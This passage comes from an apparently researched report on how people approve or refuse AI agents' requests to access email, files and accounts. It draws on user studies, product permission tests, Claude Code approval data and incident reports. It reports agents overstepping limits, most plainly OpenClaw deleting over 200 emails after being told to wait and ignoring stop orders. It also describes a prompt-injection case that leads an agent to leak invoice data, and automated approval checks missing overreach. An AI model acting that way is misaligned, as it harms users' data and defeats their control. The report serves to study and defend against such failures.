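- A third group of 35 wrote rules before the day began. They chose whether the agent should go ahead automatically, ask first or never act when it wanted to spend money, send or publish information, delete something, or access private information. Five harmless actions outside these categories, such as searching the inbox for trip confirmations, ran without a prompt.

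Written rules let people decide once, in words they understand, and cut the average number of prompts from 18 to about 11. But they saved little time. People with rules took 129 seconds on average, including the time spent writing them, compared with 142 for those who decided every action, and the difference could be due to chance.

### How much overreach went ahead

People with rules stopped about 40% of the overreach, compared with 60% for those who decided every action and 54% for those with automated review. In Yan's adjusted estimate, the rules group stopped 20 percentage points less than the group that decided every action (95% confidence interval 8 to 32 points). The gap between the rules and automated review groups is less certain, and was no longer statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. All three groups let the agent complete most of the work they had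 asked for.

The table shows how often people approved each overreach action when they saw a prompt for it. In the rules group, the number of people who saw each prompt depended on their rules.

| Overreach action | Decided every action (34 people) | Automated review (44) | Written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% of 31 |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% of 31 |
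| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% of 29 |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% of 23 |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% of 31 |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% of 31 |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% of 23 |
| All prompts for overreach | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% of 199 |

Some of these approvals may not be mistakes. Yan classed an action as overreach if the day's stated goals didn't require it, but a participant might still have been glad of the insurance. Most people evidently saw nothing wrong with the call to the airport. Excluding that call lowers the approval rates to 32% for people who decided everything and 61% for people with rules, so the call doesn't explain the gap between the two groups.

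Participants' answers before the task provide better evidence that some people approved things they didn't want. They had said how they would want an agent to handle similar actions. In the rules group, 56 of the prompts for overreach concerned something the person had said the agent should never do, and participants approved 24 of them. Some may have changed their minds once they saw the details, but Yan didn't ask for their reasons.

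The results for automated review are also discouraging. The model referred all seven overreach actions to the participants, who approved almost half of them despite having been warned that it would refer uncertain cases. Blocking every action the model referred would have stopped all the overreach, but also three actions the user needed, including booking a ride to the airport.

### Why most of the rules were "ask"

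The 35 people in the rules group wrote 140 rules and chose "ask" for 114 of them. They decided in advance in only 26 rules, of which 16 forbade a kind of action and 10 allowed one.

"Ask" was often a reasonable choice. Someone who wants an agent to delete junk mail but not old records can't express that in a single rule about deletion. In 66 cases, a person gave different answers about two examples from the same category, and in 53 of them the person then chose "ask" as the rule. But people often avoided a firm rule even when their answers agreed. In 22 cases they answered "never" to both examples or "automatically" to both, and they chose the matching rule in only 11.

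Choosing "never" for private information would have blocked two overreach actions without blocking anything useful. Ten people chose "never", 23 chose "ask", and two let the agent go ahead. The participants couldn't have known what the script contained, and a real agent that can never read private messages couldn't do some useful jobs.

People also want to be asked when they use a working agent. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) gave 20 computer science students five tasks to complete with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer. The agent had a test email account and folders of made-up documents. One task was to write and send an email to a professor, and OpenClaw sent the email without showing it to the student first.

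Afterwards, the students rated from 1 to 5 how much they wanted the agent to ask before acting. The email chore scored 4.65, and no other chore scored above 2.85. Trust was lowest for the email chore, at 3.10. One student admitted telling OpenClaw to send the email, but wrote that "there should exist a guardrail to prevent it from taking final actions".

The researchers thought another task, checking which file to submit for a grade, had higher stakes. Yet the students had little desire to be asked first (2.40), probably because the agent only gave advice, which they could check themselves. The email, by contrast, went to another person and couldn't be taken back. Pochampally and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which of these differences mattered most.

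The students complained that they had no chance to check the email. A prompt would have given them that chance, but Yan's results suggest that it might not have stopped many emails they would later regret.

### Whether writing rules made people approve more

In the rules group, 148 overreach actions went ahead, 133 of them because people approved them when asked. The rules allowed the other 15 without a prompt and blocked another 31, so they weren't especially lax.

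People who wrote rules allowed 66.8% of the overreach they saw, while people who decided everything allowed 40.3%. This doesn't establish that writing rules made people more willing to approve, because the comparison isn't fully randomised. People who decided everything saw all seven overreach actions. People with rules saw a prompt only for categories they had set to "ask", so those who chose "never" weren't counted, and they were probably the people most likely to refuse.

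Even if people would have refused every overreach action that their rules handled without a prompt, the rules group would have approved 133 of 245 actions (54%), still more than the 40% approved by people who decided everything. The missing refusals therefore can't explain the whole gap, but they matter more for some individual actions. On the same assumption, approval for reading private messages falls from 74% to 49%, compared with 35% for people who decided everything. With about 35 people in each group, chance could easily produce the remaining difference.

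The share of overreaching actions that went ahead is a fairer measure, because it includes everyone in each group, whatever their rules. The agent read the private messages of 19 of the 35 people with rules, including two who had allowed it in advance. Yan's totals imply that it deleted the timesheet for 22 of them, including five who had let it delete things automatically. Among the 34 people who decided everything themselves, 12 let the agent read the messages and 12 let it delete the timesheet.

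However, only 16 of the 35 people in the rules group were randomly assigned to it. Yan recruited the other 19 later, for that group alone, because it was smaller than the other two. When Yan left out the later recruits, people with rules stopped 25 points less overreach than those who decided everything, so the extra recruitment doesn't seem to have created the result. But 16 people is a small group, and the confidence interval runs from about 10 to 40 points.

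Nobody knows why people with rules approved more. A higher proportion of overreach among their prompts doesn't seem to explain it, because seven of the ten prompts under automated review were overreach, and approval there was much lower. People who had asked to be consulted may have taken the prompt as a sign that the agent was behaving well and judged the request more favorably, but this is only a guess. If the rules had reassured them, they might also have reported feeling more in control than the other groups, but they didn't.

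Yan, the paper's only author, ran the study without institutional backing or a formal ethics review. Yan preregistered the main plans before collecting the data, but the analysis of approvals at prompts came later and was exploratory. The experiment would be worth repeating with random assignment throughout and categories that let people distinguish junk mail from old records. For now, the study is decent evidence that letting people write rules doesn't by itself protect them, and weaker evidence that writing rules makes them approve more.

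### When the prompt leaves out the problem

Yan's prompts described each action accurately, but a real prompt can be accurate and still leave out the reason to refuse. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A prompt injection in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the full invoice records into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so a careful person might well approve.

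The researchers asked 80 unpaid volunteers to judge 12 requests each, half harmless and half unsafe. The requests involved email, calendars, documents and purchasing. Each volunteer used one of four prompts, with 20 people per prompt.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
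| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The details, the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined effect in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

According to the last prompt in the invoice example, the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. The prompt didn't label this as a violation, so people still had to compare the action with their instruction.

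The drop from 55.0% to 32.5% suggests that many approvals came from missing information rather than a reflex to click. The benefit of the final statement is less certain. After adjustment, the statement lowered unsafe approvals by about 8 points, but the plausible range runs from a 20-point drop to a 4-point rise. It made no difference when the problem depended on several linked steps. In those cases, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests whether they saw the log or the statement.

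Hossain and colleagues didn't preregister their analysis, and real users would see far fewer unsafe requests than the participants did. The better prompts also took 33 seconds each. At that rate, 18 would take about ten minutes, while Yan's participants got through 18 in less than two and a half minutes. Few people would accept that delay for routine chores, so detailed prompts probably make most sense for a small number of serious actions.

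### Well-written messages and plausible plans

People can also miss a visible problem. *Privacy Leakage Overshadowed by Views of AI* (Zhang, Guo and Li, 2024) describes an agent that looks at a user's calendar while answering an email from his manager. The user, John, has been meeting other employers, and the agent's reply mentions that he is "talking to a few companies about switching jobs". John gave the agent access to his calendar and wanted it to answer the email, but he presumably didn't want the reply to reveal his job search.

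The example comes from earlier work by Shao and colleagues, and the study used six other situations. The study, first posted in November 2024, asked 300 people in the United States to write a message or social media post, such as a reply to their mother's question about work. They then saw an agent's version and said whether they preferred their own, preferred the agent's or thought both were good. The survey didn't mention privacy until after they had answered, when the researchers pointed out the sensitive details and asked how harmful it would be to share them.

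On average, people's own messages revealed 15.7% of the details they later rated as harmful. If everyone had sent the version they preferred, the figure would have been 38.4%. If people who liked both versions had sent the agent's, which seems likely when the agent has already written it, the figure would have been 55.0%. 48% of people either preferred the agent's version or liked both.

These percentages don't measure how often agents leak information, because the researchers picked agent messages that contained every sensitive detail. The messages came from older models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and a newer agent might leave out more of the details. People also rated the harm after the researchers had explained why the details were sensitive, which may have raised the ratings. Unlike someone reviewing a draft in Gmail, participants couldn't edit the agent's message, and some who liked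 it might have removed a line before sending it if they could have.

The reasons people gave are more useful. A clustering algorithm sorted nearly all of the participants into six groups according to their choices, trust and views on privacy:

- In the largest group (28%), people rejected the agent's message and mentioned privacy.
- Two groups (13% and 7%) also preferred their own message, usually without thinking of privacy. Many liked it because it sounded more like them. The larger group later recognised some harm in the agent's version, while the smaller one didn't.
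- Another 21% accepted the agent's message and later rated some of its details as harmful. They had often praised it for being detailed.
- A further 19% accepted it and saw no harm even after the explanation.
- The last 10% had included the same harmful details in their own message.

So about a fifth of the participants rejected a leak for reasons largely unrelated to it. If agents learn to write more like their users, those people may start accepting such messages. Zhang, Guo and Li also found that 64% of participants wanted to review an agent's message before it was sent. As with the students who used OpenClaw, wanting to review messages is weak evidence of how well someone will do it.

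Plans can be persuasive in the same way. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether people trust an agent more wisely if they help to supervise it. An agent based on GPT-3.5 wrote a step-by-step plan for each of six simulated tasks and then carried it out. The tasks included booking a flight, paying a credit card bill and planning a trip to Japan, but none involved email. The 248 participants were in four groups. One group could edit the plan, one could approve or correct each action, one could do both, and one just watched.

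Taking part didn't make people better judges of the agent. In the three tasks that began with a flawed plan, between 3% and 27% of each group judged the plan correctly by the researchers' standard, compared with between 75% and 97% when the plan was sound. People tended to trust the plan whether or not it was sound. The researchers suggest that the plans looked right because they were neatly structured.

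That standard was rather strict, because people in the credit card task counted as wrong for trusting an imperfect plan even though the agent completed the task correctly 78% of the time when nobody stepped in. The trip to Japan is a more convincing case. The plan was sound, but the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Only 3% to 6% of trips came out right when people couldn't intervene. Letting people check each action raised that to 22% to 23%, so most trips were still wrong.

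User involvement also did some harm, as people who could edit the plans made the good ones slightly worse on average and found the work more demanding. A person who checks everything may make good work worse and still miss an action that needs correcting. He and colleagues conclude that the amount of supervision should depend on the task and the user.

### What people do without a real account at stake

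Of the four habits, these studies come closest to testing approval of requests regardless of their content. In Yan's study, participants who decided whether to allow each action allowed 94% of the actions they needed and 40% of those that overreached, so most were paying some attention. But they made only 18 decisions in about 11 minutes, which is too short a time to show whether their attention would fade, as it did among Vance and colleagues' students. The interviews in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggest that repeated approval can reflect fatigue rather than preference.

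The studies provide only limited evidence about whether people accept access because it seems necessary. An agent helping with a travel budget has a plausible reason to read bank transactions, and between 35% and 65% of the people who saw that request approved it. To test the habit, Yan would have needed to offer the same access with a good reason and with a poor one. Zhang, Guo and Li's participants liked detailed messages, which suggests that usefulness can distract people from privacy, but they were choosing between finished messages, not deciding what the agent could read.

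Trust transfer is harder to test with an invented account because the account contains none of the participant's own email for Google to protect. Participants would know that they were not at risk, even if a familiar company's name appeared on the screen.

None of the studies can show whether people review access they granted earlier. The rules in Yan's study lasted for one imaginary day, so nobody had time to forget them or to stop using the agent.

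As with Wu and colleagues' imaginary data, it isn't clear whether people would be more careful with their own accounts. The students who used OpenClaw were fairly hesitant to give it access to theirs. People would also know things that a simulation can't supply, such as whether they still need an old timesheet. On the other hand, Yan told participants to make decisions as the agent acted, and they had nothing else to do, whereas people usually connect an agent to a real inbox so that they can stop thinking about their email.

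## Interviews, usage records and product tests of agents in use

People can show a habit only in the decisions a product leaves to them, and those decisions vary considerably between agents. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tested five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in late May and early June. They connected Claude and ChatGPT to a Gmail account created for the experiment and asked each to draft and send an email. They repeated the tasks under every permission setting, then revoked access and checked whether the agent could still use it.

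| Agent | What users could set | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, in chat | "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked" for each tool | It created an email draft without asking under "Needs approval" |
| ChatGPT, in chat | Nothing in advance | It asked before every action that needed permission, and users couldn't turn this off |
| Claude Cowork, which works with files on the user's computer | Access to a folder | Old sessions kept the access, and users couldn't revoke it |
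| Codex, OpenAI's coding agent | Prompts, or an automated review of each action | The review covered every tool in the session or none |
| ChatGPT's agent mode, which operates a remote browser | Nothing | It used Gmail without any permission setting |

Michael and Roesner conclude that commercial agents tend either to interrupt users constantly or to let a language model decide, giving users little say in how it does so.

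Runtime prompts are common in other products too. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, examined 21 agent systems in use as of April and found each of three methods in 14 to 16 of them: runtime approval, rules written in advance, and settings for how much the agent can access.

### A draft that appeared without a prompt

The most surprising result was that Claude created a draft without showing a prompt, although the researchers had set its tool for creating drafts to "Needs approval". The browser's log recorded that the action required no approval. When the researchers asked why, Claude answered that it had inferred permission from their request. They reproduced the behaviour at least three times in June and July, and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July.

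Michael and Roesner believe a language model was reviewing the action without telling the user. They may be right, but a fixed exemption for drafts could have produced the same log entry. The log doesn't record why the draft needed no approval, and Claude's explanation is weak evidence because a model can give a plausible reason unrelated to the cause. An Anthropic help page mentions approval for sending, replying and forwarding, but lists drafting without mentioning approval.

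A draft does little harm, since it stays in the mailbox until someone sends it, and the researchers had asked for this one. The missing prompt matters more because users who choose "Needs approval" will reasonably assume that Claude has changed nothing in their mailbox if they see no prompt. At the time, they could be sure of that only by blocking the tool.

### What the companies have changed since

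Anthropic now offers automated review openly, as Auto mode, and has made it the default. According to an October update to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the change would take effect in the last week of that month for new sessions in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. People who want to approve actions in Gmail or Calendar themselves can switch to Manual, or set a tool to "Always ask" where Anthropic offers that option. A new test would be needed to find out whether creating a draft now triggers a prompt in Manual mode.

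The new default makes Claude work more like an ordinary OAuth app, because a person who connects Gmail and doesn't change the settings may now see few permission prompts after the consent screen.

OpenAI has also moved away from constant prompts. It now lists "Allow low-risk actions" as an option for ChatGPT, which leaves the user relying on someone else's judgement of what is low-risk. Users can also set defaults for the whole account before they connect a particular app. A standing permission can therefore already be in place when someone connects their email, though they may not have had email in mind when they set it.

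Some employers' policies determine when ChatGPT prompts users for approval, so records from those accounts would reflect administrators' preferences more than users' habits.

### Agents that work through a browser

ChatGPT's agent mode had no permission settings for its remote browser, so Michael and Roesner could not approve or refuse its actions in advance. It did things without asking that ChatGPT needed permission for in chat, including using Gmail.

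An agent that operates a browser can use Gmail's ordinary web pages, so its user may never see an OAuth consent screen or a list of scopes. The user then has little occasion to apply habits learned from consent screens. It is unclear whether OpenAI has added permission settings to agent mode since the test.

Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes a browser agent that can ask before each action and offers choices such as "Allow this action" and "Always allow actions on this site". A settings page lists the sites the user always allows, shows a history of permissions and lets the user revoke them.

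These permissions apply to websites, so they are broader in one respect than OAuth scopes. A person who always allows actions on Gmail's site has apparently allowed both reading and sending. Claude must still ask before it downloads a file or enters potentially sensitive information, and Anthropic prohibits it from permanently deleting emails in any mode. The guide also advises people to watch closely, or return to manual approval, when Claude sends messages in their name, but automatic approval is the default in the newer version of the side panel.

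### Taking access back

Michael and Roesner found that when they gave Claude Cowork permission to read or delete files in a folder, the permission stayed with that session. New sessions started without it, but reopening the old session restored it. The only ways they found to end it permanently were to use the computer's own access controls, where available, or to uninstall the app.

Zhang and Wang surveyed 18 web agents in *Towards Human-Centered Agent Authorization* (2026). According to Michael and Roesner's summary, the survey found that permissions were too coarse and that revocation options were missing or deceptive. The access that took effect in the system was also often broader than what users had authorised while working with an agent. Claude's connector switch creates a similar gap, because switching a connector off leaves Claude signed in to the account.

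Cowork's users had no button to remove access, even if they knew that it remained. A leftover permission therefore doesn't necessarily show neglect or a misunderstanding like the ones Balash and colleagues found among Google users.

Academic designs often do no better on this point. Of the 21 research proposals that Michael and Roesner reviewed, only six clearly let people change or revoke a permission later. Two others learned from each decision to allow or deny an action but gave users no way to prevent or undo that learning. Commercial agents usually do let people change their permissions later.

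### How developers say they handle requests

The fullest account of how people handle real permission prompts comes from software developers. *Let the Agent Do It?* reports interviews with 18 practitioners, held between June and August 2026, and a later survey of 115. Participants used agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which ask for permission to edit files or run commands. The table shows some answers from the 107 survey respondents who continued to the questions about permissions. They could choose more than one answer.

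| What people said | Share |
|---|---|
| They read requests carefully | 47.7% |
| They skim them | 33.6% |
| They approve by default | 20.6% |
| They have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| They take more care over requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges | 76.6% |
| They take more care when a request is unexpected | 63.6% |

Most of these people say they look for signs of danger and save their attention for requests that show them. Nearly all (98.1%) said they were more likely to grant an agent read-only access, and about two thirds (67.3%) were less likely to approve a request that didn't fit the task.

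Respondents probably made themselves sound more careful than they are. Elsewhere in the survey, 70.1% said they paid close attention to permissions, but fewer than half said they read the requests carefully. Some may feel attentive because they stop at alarming requests, but they can only do so if they notice which requests are alarming.

Several interviewees said their attention faded. One had worried about permissions at first, then saw that the agent kept asking for similar things and "stopped caring". Another complained that having to click every ten seconds defeated the purpose of using a fast tool. A third often approved requests without much thought because of a deadline.

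The researchers conclude that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or time pressure, and that an agent shouldn't treat it as proof of what the person will want in future. A system like Wu and colleagues', which learns from past decisions, could wrongly infer preferences from a tired user's clicks.

People may approve requests quickly out of trust as well as fatigue. Someone who has seen fifty harmless requests has a fairly good reason to expect the next one to be harmless, and 31.8% of those surveyed said they watched an agent less closely once it had proved reliable. Fatigue is believable because interviewees described it in themselves, but the interviews can't show how many approvals it accounts for.

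The effect of a refusal can also be unclear. One interviewee turned down several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and carried on with the work. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the agent had complied with the refusals or found a way around them. Refusing an OAuth scope is more final, because the platform enforces the refusal. Another interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace to change one project, and it also changed others, which its permissions allowed but the task didn't call for.

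### What Claude Code's records show

Usage records show what people did, even if they don't remember it or won't admit it. Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approve 97% of permission prompts. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported 93%. The difference doesn't show that people have become less careful, because the mix of users and prompts may have changed between the two counts.

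A high approval rate is weak evidence of habit by itself, because a careful person would also approve nearly every prompt if nearly all of them concerned routine commands. Anthropic provides a more informative comparison, reporting that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they are asked to approve but only 3% of individual permission requests. The same people evidently do push back when they have something to object to. But people can also reject a plan because they want the work done differently, so many of the rejections may have nothing to do with safety.

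Many Claude Code users also arrange to see fewer prompts. By June 2026, 62% had either used the mode that bypasses permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the typed instructions that run programs. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. Claude Code still asked for approval by default at that time, so these users had chosen to change that.

This looks very different from the simulated studies by Yan and by Wu and colleagues, in which people mostly wanted the agent to keep asking. The developers differed from the typical participant in those studies and had different tasks, but many had probably also answered far more prompts.

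Experience seems to matter within Claude Code as well. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run without any manual approval in about 20% of them, while people who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Those who kept using the product that long may have trusted it more from the start, so each person's behaviour may have changed by less than this difference.

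The experienced users interrupted Claude in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for newer users, so they hadn't simply stopped watching. Anthropic interprets this as a different way of supervising, in which people let the agent work and step in when something looks wrong. The interruptions fit that reading, although users most often interrupted to supply missing technical details or corrections, and another 17% of interruptions happened because Claude was slow or doing too much. Stepping in is also too late if the agent has already taken an action that can't be undone.

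### One dangerous command among the routine ones

To find out whether people read permission prompts, researchers have to include one that should be refused. Anthropic did this with 1,053 testers hired through a research company for a coding study. Partway through each session, a permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no damage. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour the study measured.

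Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused the command. Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). People refused about 17% of commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The decline resembles the one Vance and colleagues measured over three weeks, but it is less certain. People who click quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, so the later results may include more of them. Fading attention also can't explain most of the failures, because five out of six people approved the command even near the start. They may have arrived with a habit of approving such prompts, failed to understand the command, or not cared what happened to a test machine. Anthropic doesn't report whether the testers could recognise the commands as dangerous when asked directly, which would have helped to separate these explanations.

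The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so the 13.6% is probably a pessimistic estimate of how well people protect their own computers. Anthropic also published the result to justify making Auto mode the default. Even so, the result suggests that showing people a prompt isn't enough to protect them.

Anthropic also examined Claude Code sessions from real work that its safety systems had flagged. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in Auto mode. Users chose their own modes and the sample included only flagged sessions, so other differences between the two groups could explain part of the gap.

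The automated check makes mistakes too. In an earlier test on 52 real cases where Claude Code had gone beyond what its user authorised, Anthropic found that the check missed 17%. It often identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to.

### How far coding resembles email

Coding agents and email agents share the features that seem to wear people down: the model chooses actions as it works, the prompts interrupt something the person wants to finish, and most requests are harmless. A person who learns to click through prompts in Claude Code might well do the same when Claude asks to label a message, but that isn't enough reason to expect 97% approval in Gmail.

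One reason is that email agents may show fewer but more consequential prompts. Engadget's *How to let Claude send emails for you* describes Gmail settings in which reading tools start at "Always allow" and tools that write or delete start at "Needs approval". Someone using those settings without Auto mode would mostly see prompts about writing or deleting. Anthropic, by contrast, describes developers making dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day. An agent that sorts a large inbox could still produce many prompts in a row.

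Mistakes in code are also easier to reverse. Developers keep earlier versions, and one interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* relied on this when an agent proposed deleting something. People can't reliably take back a delivered email, which may be why the students who used OpenClaw wanted it to ask before sending one.

Email prompts should also be easier to understand than prompts to run shell commands. People who don't know shell syntax may not be able to tell what a command will do, whereas most people can tell that a message is about to go to their manager. But they may still overlook a sensitive detail in the message, as many of Zhang and colleagues' participants did.

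In the survey, 58.9% of developers said they would never give an agent access to email or other personal information. But the question grouped email with all other personal information, and the developers were thinking about coding agents, which seldom need to read anyone's mail. Wu and colleagues' participants usually approved requests for work email when the task called for it. The survey result is therefore poor evidence that people will refuse to connect an email assistant, but better evidence that they consider whether the access fits the job.

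These differences also limit how far the Auto mode results apply to email. Anthropic says its data are specific to Claude Code, although it used the findings to strengthen Auto mode in its other products. A command that deletes a production database looks dangerous to almost anyone. But whether an agent should tell Priya about Maya's dentist appointment depends on what Maya wants Priya to know, and an automated check may have no way to find that out.

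### Figures that nobody seems to have published

Searches found no published figures for how many people have connected their email or calendar to Claude or ChatGPT, how often they approve the prompts that follow, or how many later review or revoke the access. Material Security's totals for AI apps in company accounts don't include these figures.

The closest data on email come from companies that build their own products on Anthropic's models. Anthropic had Claude rate nearly a million tool calls for autonomy and risk on scales from 1 to 10. Two of the more autonomous groups of calls were for monitoring email for urgent business messages (7.5 for autonomy) and automatically sending meeting reminders (7.6). Both scored 1.7 for risk. So some agents already do this work without close instructions, although a few of the calls may have come from tests.

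Of all the calls, 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. These figures don't describe people using a Gmail connector. Nearly half of the calls concerned software engineering, and Anthropic couldn't see whether anyone later checked the work in a customer's own system.

There is also no good evidence on whether people review what their agents can do. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, 57.9% of the people who answered the permission questions wanted a lasting record of the agent's activity, and 56.1% wanted finer control over permissions or resources. One interviewee asked for a single place to see which permissions were active. Even if people want such a page, they may seldom open it, just as the Google users rarely reviewed their connected apps.

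The companies could answer much of this from their own records. The most useful figures would be approval rates for each email and calendar tool, and how long a connector stays connected after a person last uses it. Independent researchers could repeat Balash and colleagues' study with volunteers' connectors and standing permissions.

### Trust in a connector that an AI company lists

A person who connects Gmail through Anthropic's directory of connectors sees two familiar companies, Anthropic and Google, before granting any access. When such a directory lists a little-known service, people might assume that the AI company vouches for it, much as a few Google users assumed that an app was safe because Google allowed it.

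Searches found no study that tests this. The closest evidence comes from *Let the Agent Do It?*, where 57.0% of the developers were more likely to grant a permission when they trusted the tool or its vendor, through experience or reputation. The question didn't separate experience from reputation, and it didn't cover services made by one company and listed by another.

People can trust a tool and still doubt what it is doing. One interviewee trusted the agent but added that this "doesn't mean it does what it claims to". An experiment could isolate the effect of a directory listing by varying only whether the page presented an unfamiliar connector as part of a known AI company's directory. Comparing listed connectors with ones that people add by hand wouldn't be enough, because the extra steps might put people off regardless of whom they trusted.

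## Incident reports after access was granted

After a user approves access to an account, that access can be misused in two ways. An outsider may obtain it, either by tricking the user into approving a fake app or by stealing tokens from the company behind a real one. Or an agent that the user meant to connect may use its access for something the user didn't want. Outsiders have obtained OAuth grants for years without needing software that makes its own choices, while an agent's misuse of its access results from such choices.

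The studies of agents mostly used invented data or test accounts, so news reports and companies' own statements are the main evidence of real harm.

### The fake "Google Docs" app

In May 2017, many Gmail users received an email from someone they knew, inviting them to work on a Google Doc. According to TechNewsWorld, the "Open in Docs" link led to Google's real OAuth page, where an app called "Google Docs" requested access to their account. Google had nothing to do with the app. Infopackets' *Phishing Scammers Try New Twist* reports that it requested permission to "Read, send, delete and manage your email" and "Manage your contacts". If the user approved, the app sent the same invitation to their contacts.

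Google's *Protecting you against phishing* says the company ended the campaign within an hour and that fewer than 0.1% of its users were affected. Tom's Hardware put the number of affected users at roughly a million. A Google statement reproduced by Fordham University (2017) says the campaign used people's contact information but exposed no other data. The attacker had permission to read and delete all of these people's mail but apparently used only the access needed to spread the message.

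The consent screen described the access correctly but misled users about who was requesting it. Anyone who compared the permissions with the app's purpose had reason to be suspicious, because opening a document doesn't require permission to delete email. But the request appeared on Google's own site, under the name of a Google product, after a message from an acquaintance. Few users would have known that Google's own apps normally don't show a consent screen.

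Many of these people probably thought the app was Google's own, so this isn't quite trust transfer. The case doesn't show whether they would have approved the same request from an app whose name they didn't know.

The attacker chose the scopes, so only Google or the user could have narrowed them. A checkbox for each permission might have helped a little, since the app couldn't have sent mail from the account of anyone who left the sending box unchecked. A prompt before an app wrote to everyone in a contact list would probably have stopped more of the attack. Google would have had to build that prompt, because an attacker has no reason to.

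### Tokens taken from an AI company

In April 2026, Vercel, which hosts websites and web applications, disclosed a break-in that had started at another company, Context AI. The previous June, Context AI had released AI Office Suite, in which people used agents to make presentations, documents and spreadsheets. Users could also let the agents act in their other apps.

Trend Micro, a security company, traces the intrusion to malware at Context AI around February. Context AI says in its *Security Update* (2026) that an intruder got into its cloud systems, probably took some users' OAuth tokens, and appears to have used one to enter Vercel's Google Workspace. According to Vercel (2026), the attacker took over an employee's Workspace account, used it to get into the employee's Vercel account, and then reached internal systems. The attacker read settings stored there for a limited number of customers.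 Such settings can include passwords and keys for other services.

Context AI says that at least one Vercel employee signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions, and that Vercel's configuration appears to have allowed this. Vercel confirms that an employee used the tool, but its bulletin doesn't mention "Allow All" or list any scopes. Context AI also had an obvious interest in drawing attention to another company's decision. Its statement doesn't make clear whether "Allow All" was a button's label or a description of the result, so it's hard to judge what the employee thought they were approving.

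The employee's approval was one of several steps in the breach. The attacker also needed the failure at Context AI, a Workspace configuration that accepted the grant, and customer settings that Vercel's systems could decrypt into readable text. Yagub Rahimov, chief executive of Polygraf AI, oversimplified when he told SecurityBrief UK that the breach happened through one employee, one AI app and "Allow All".

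Narrower access might well have prevented the break-in, but that depends on how the attacker used a token to take control of the whole Workspace account, which neither company explains. A runtime prompt in Context AI's product almost certainly wouldn't have helped, because the attacker could present the token to Google without going through the agent. Google enforces a token's scope no matter who presents it, so that limit would still have applied. Vercel could also have required an administrator to approve the app before anyone connected it.

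The product's use of agents matters here, even though no agent made a bad decision. A company whose agents work in people's other accounts needs to hold tokens for those accounts, and tokens that grant broad access are worth stealing. Vercel described the source of the incident as a small AI tool with hundreds of users across many organisations.

Context AI had shut the product down by the time it made its statement, but closing a product doesn't necessarily end the access it was granted. Vercel urged Workspace administrators and account owners to check for the app immediately.

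### The agent that was told to wait

In February 2026, the open-source agent OpenClaw deleted more than 200 emails belonging to Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab. Yue had asked it to look through an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to", according to TechBriefly (2026). Pochampally and colleagues later gave the same program to students.

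Screenshots described by Krebs on Security (2026) show that Yue used her phone to order the agent to stop, but it carried on. She had to run to the computer it was working on and shut down its processes.

The Meta executive had tried the agent on a test inbox for weeks, and The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reports that its good performance there had gained her trust. But her real inbox was much larger. LatestLY's *OpenClaw Error* reports that the failure happened during "compaction", when an agent's software shortens the record of a long session so that the model can keep working. The shortened record can leave out an instruction, which would explain why the agent waited for approval in the test inbox but not in the real one.

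The agent later wrote "I violated it", according to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*. This reply is poor evidence of what caused the violation, as was Claude's explanation of its unprompted draft.

Yue's confirmation step existed only as a sentence in a conversation. Ordinary software can also fail when it has more data to handle, but a programmer who writes a confirmation step into a mail program doesn't expect it to disappear because the inbox is full. Yan, who opens the paper on overreach with Yue's case, points out that a natural-language instruction isn't necessarily an enforced boundary. Michael and Roesner have a category for permission systems like this, which rely on the agent's best efforts to comply.

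A narrower grant would have prevented the deletions. Yue wanted suggestions, which an agent can make with read-only access. She would have had to delete the messages herself or widen the access later, but that is a minor inconvenience for a first attempt on a real inbox.

A runtime prompt enforced by software outside the model would probably have worked too, since she had already decided that nothing should happen without her approval. A single prompt for the whole batch would have worked best. With 200 separate prompts, she might have started approving them without looking, as students in Vance and colleagues' study did with far fewer.

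### The pickup that Muse arranged

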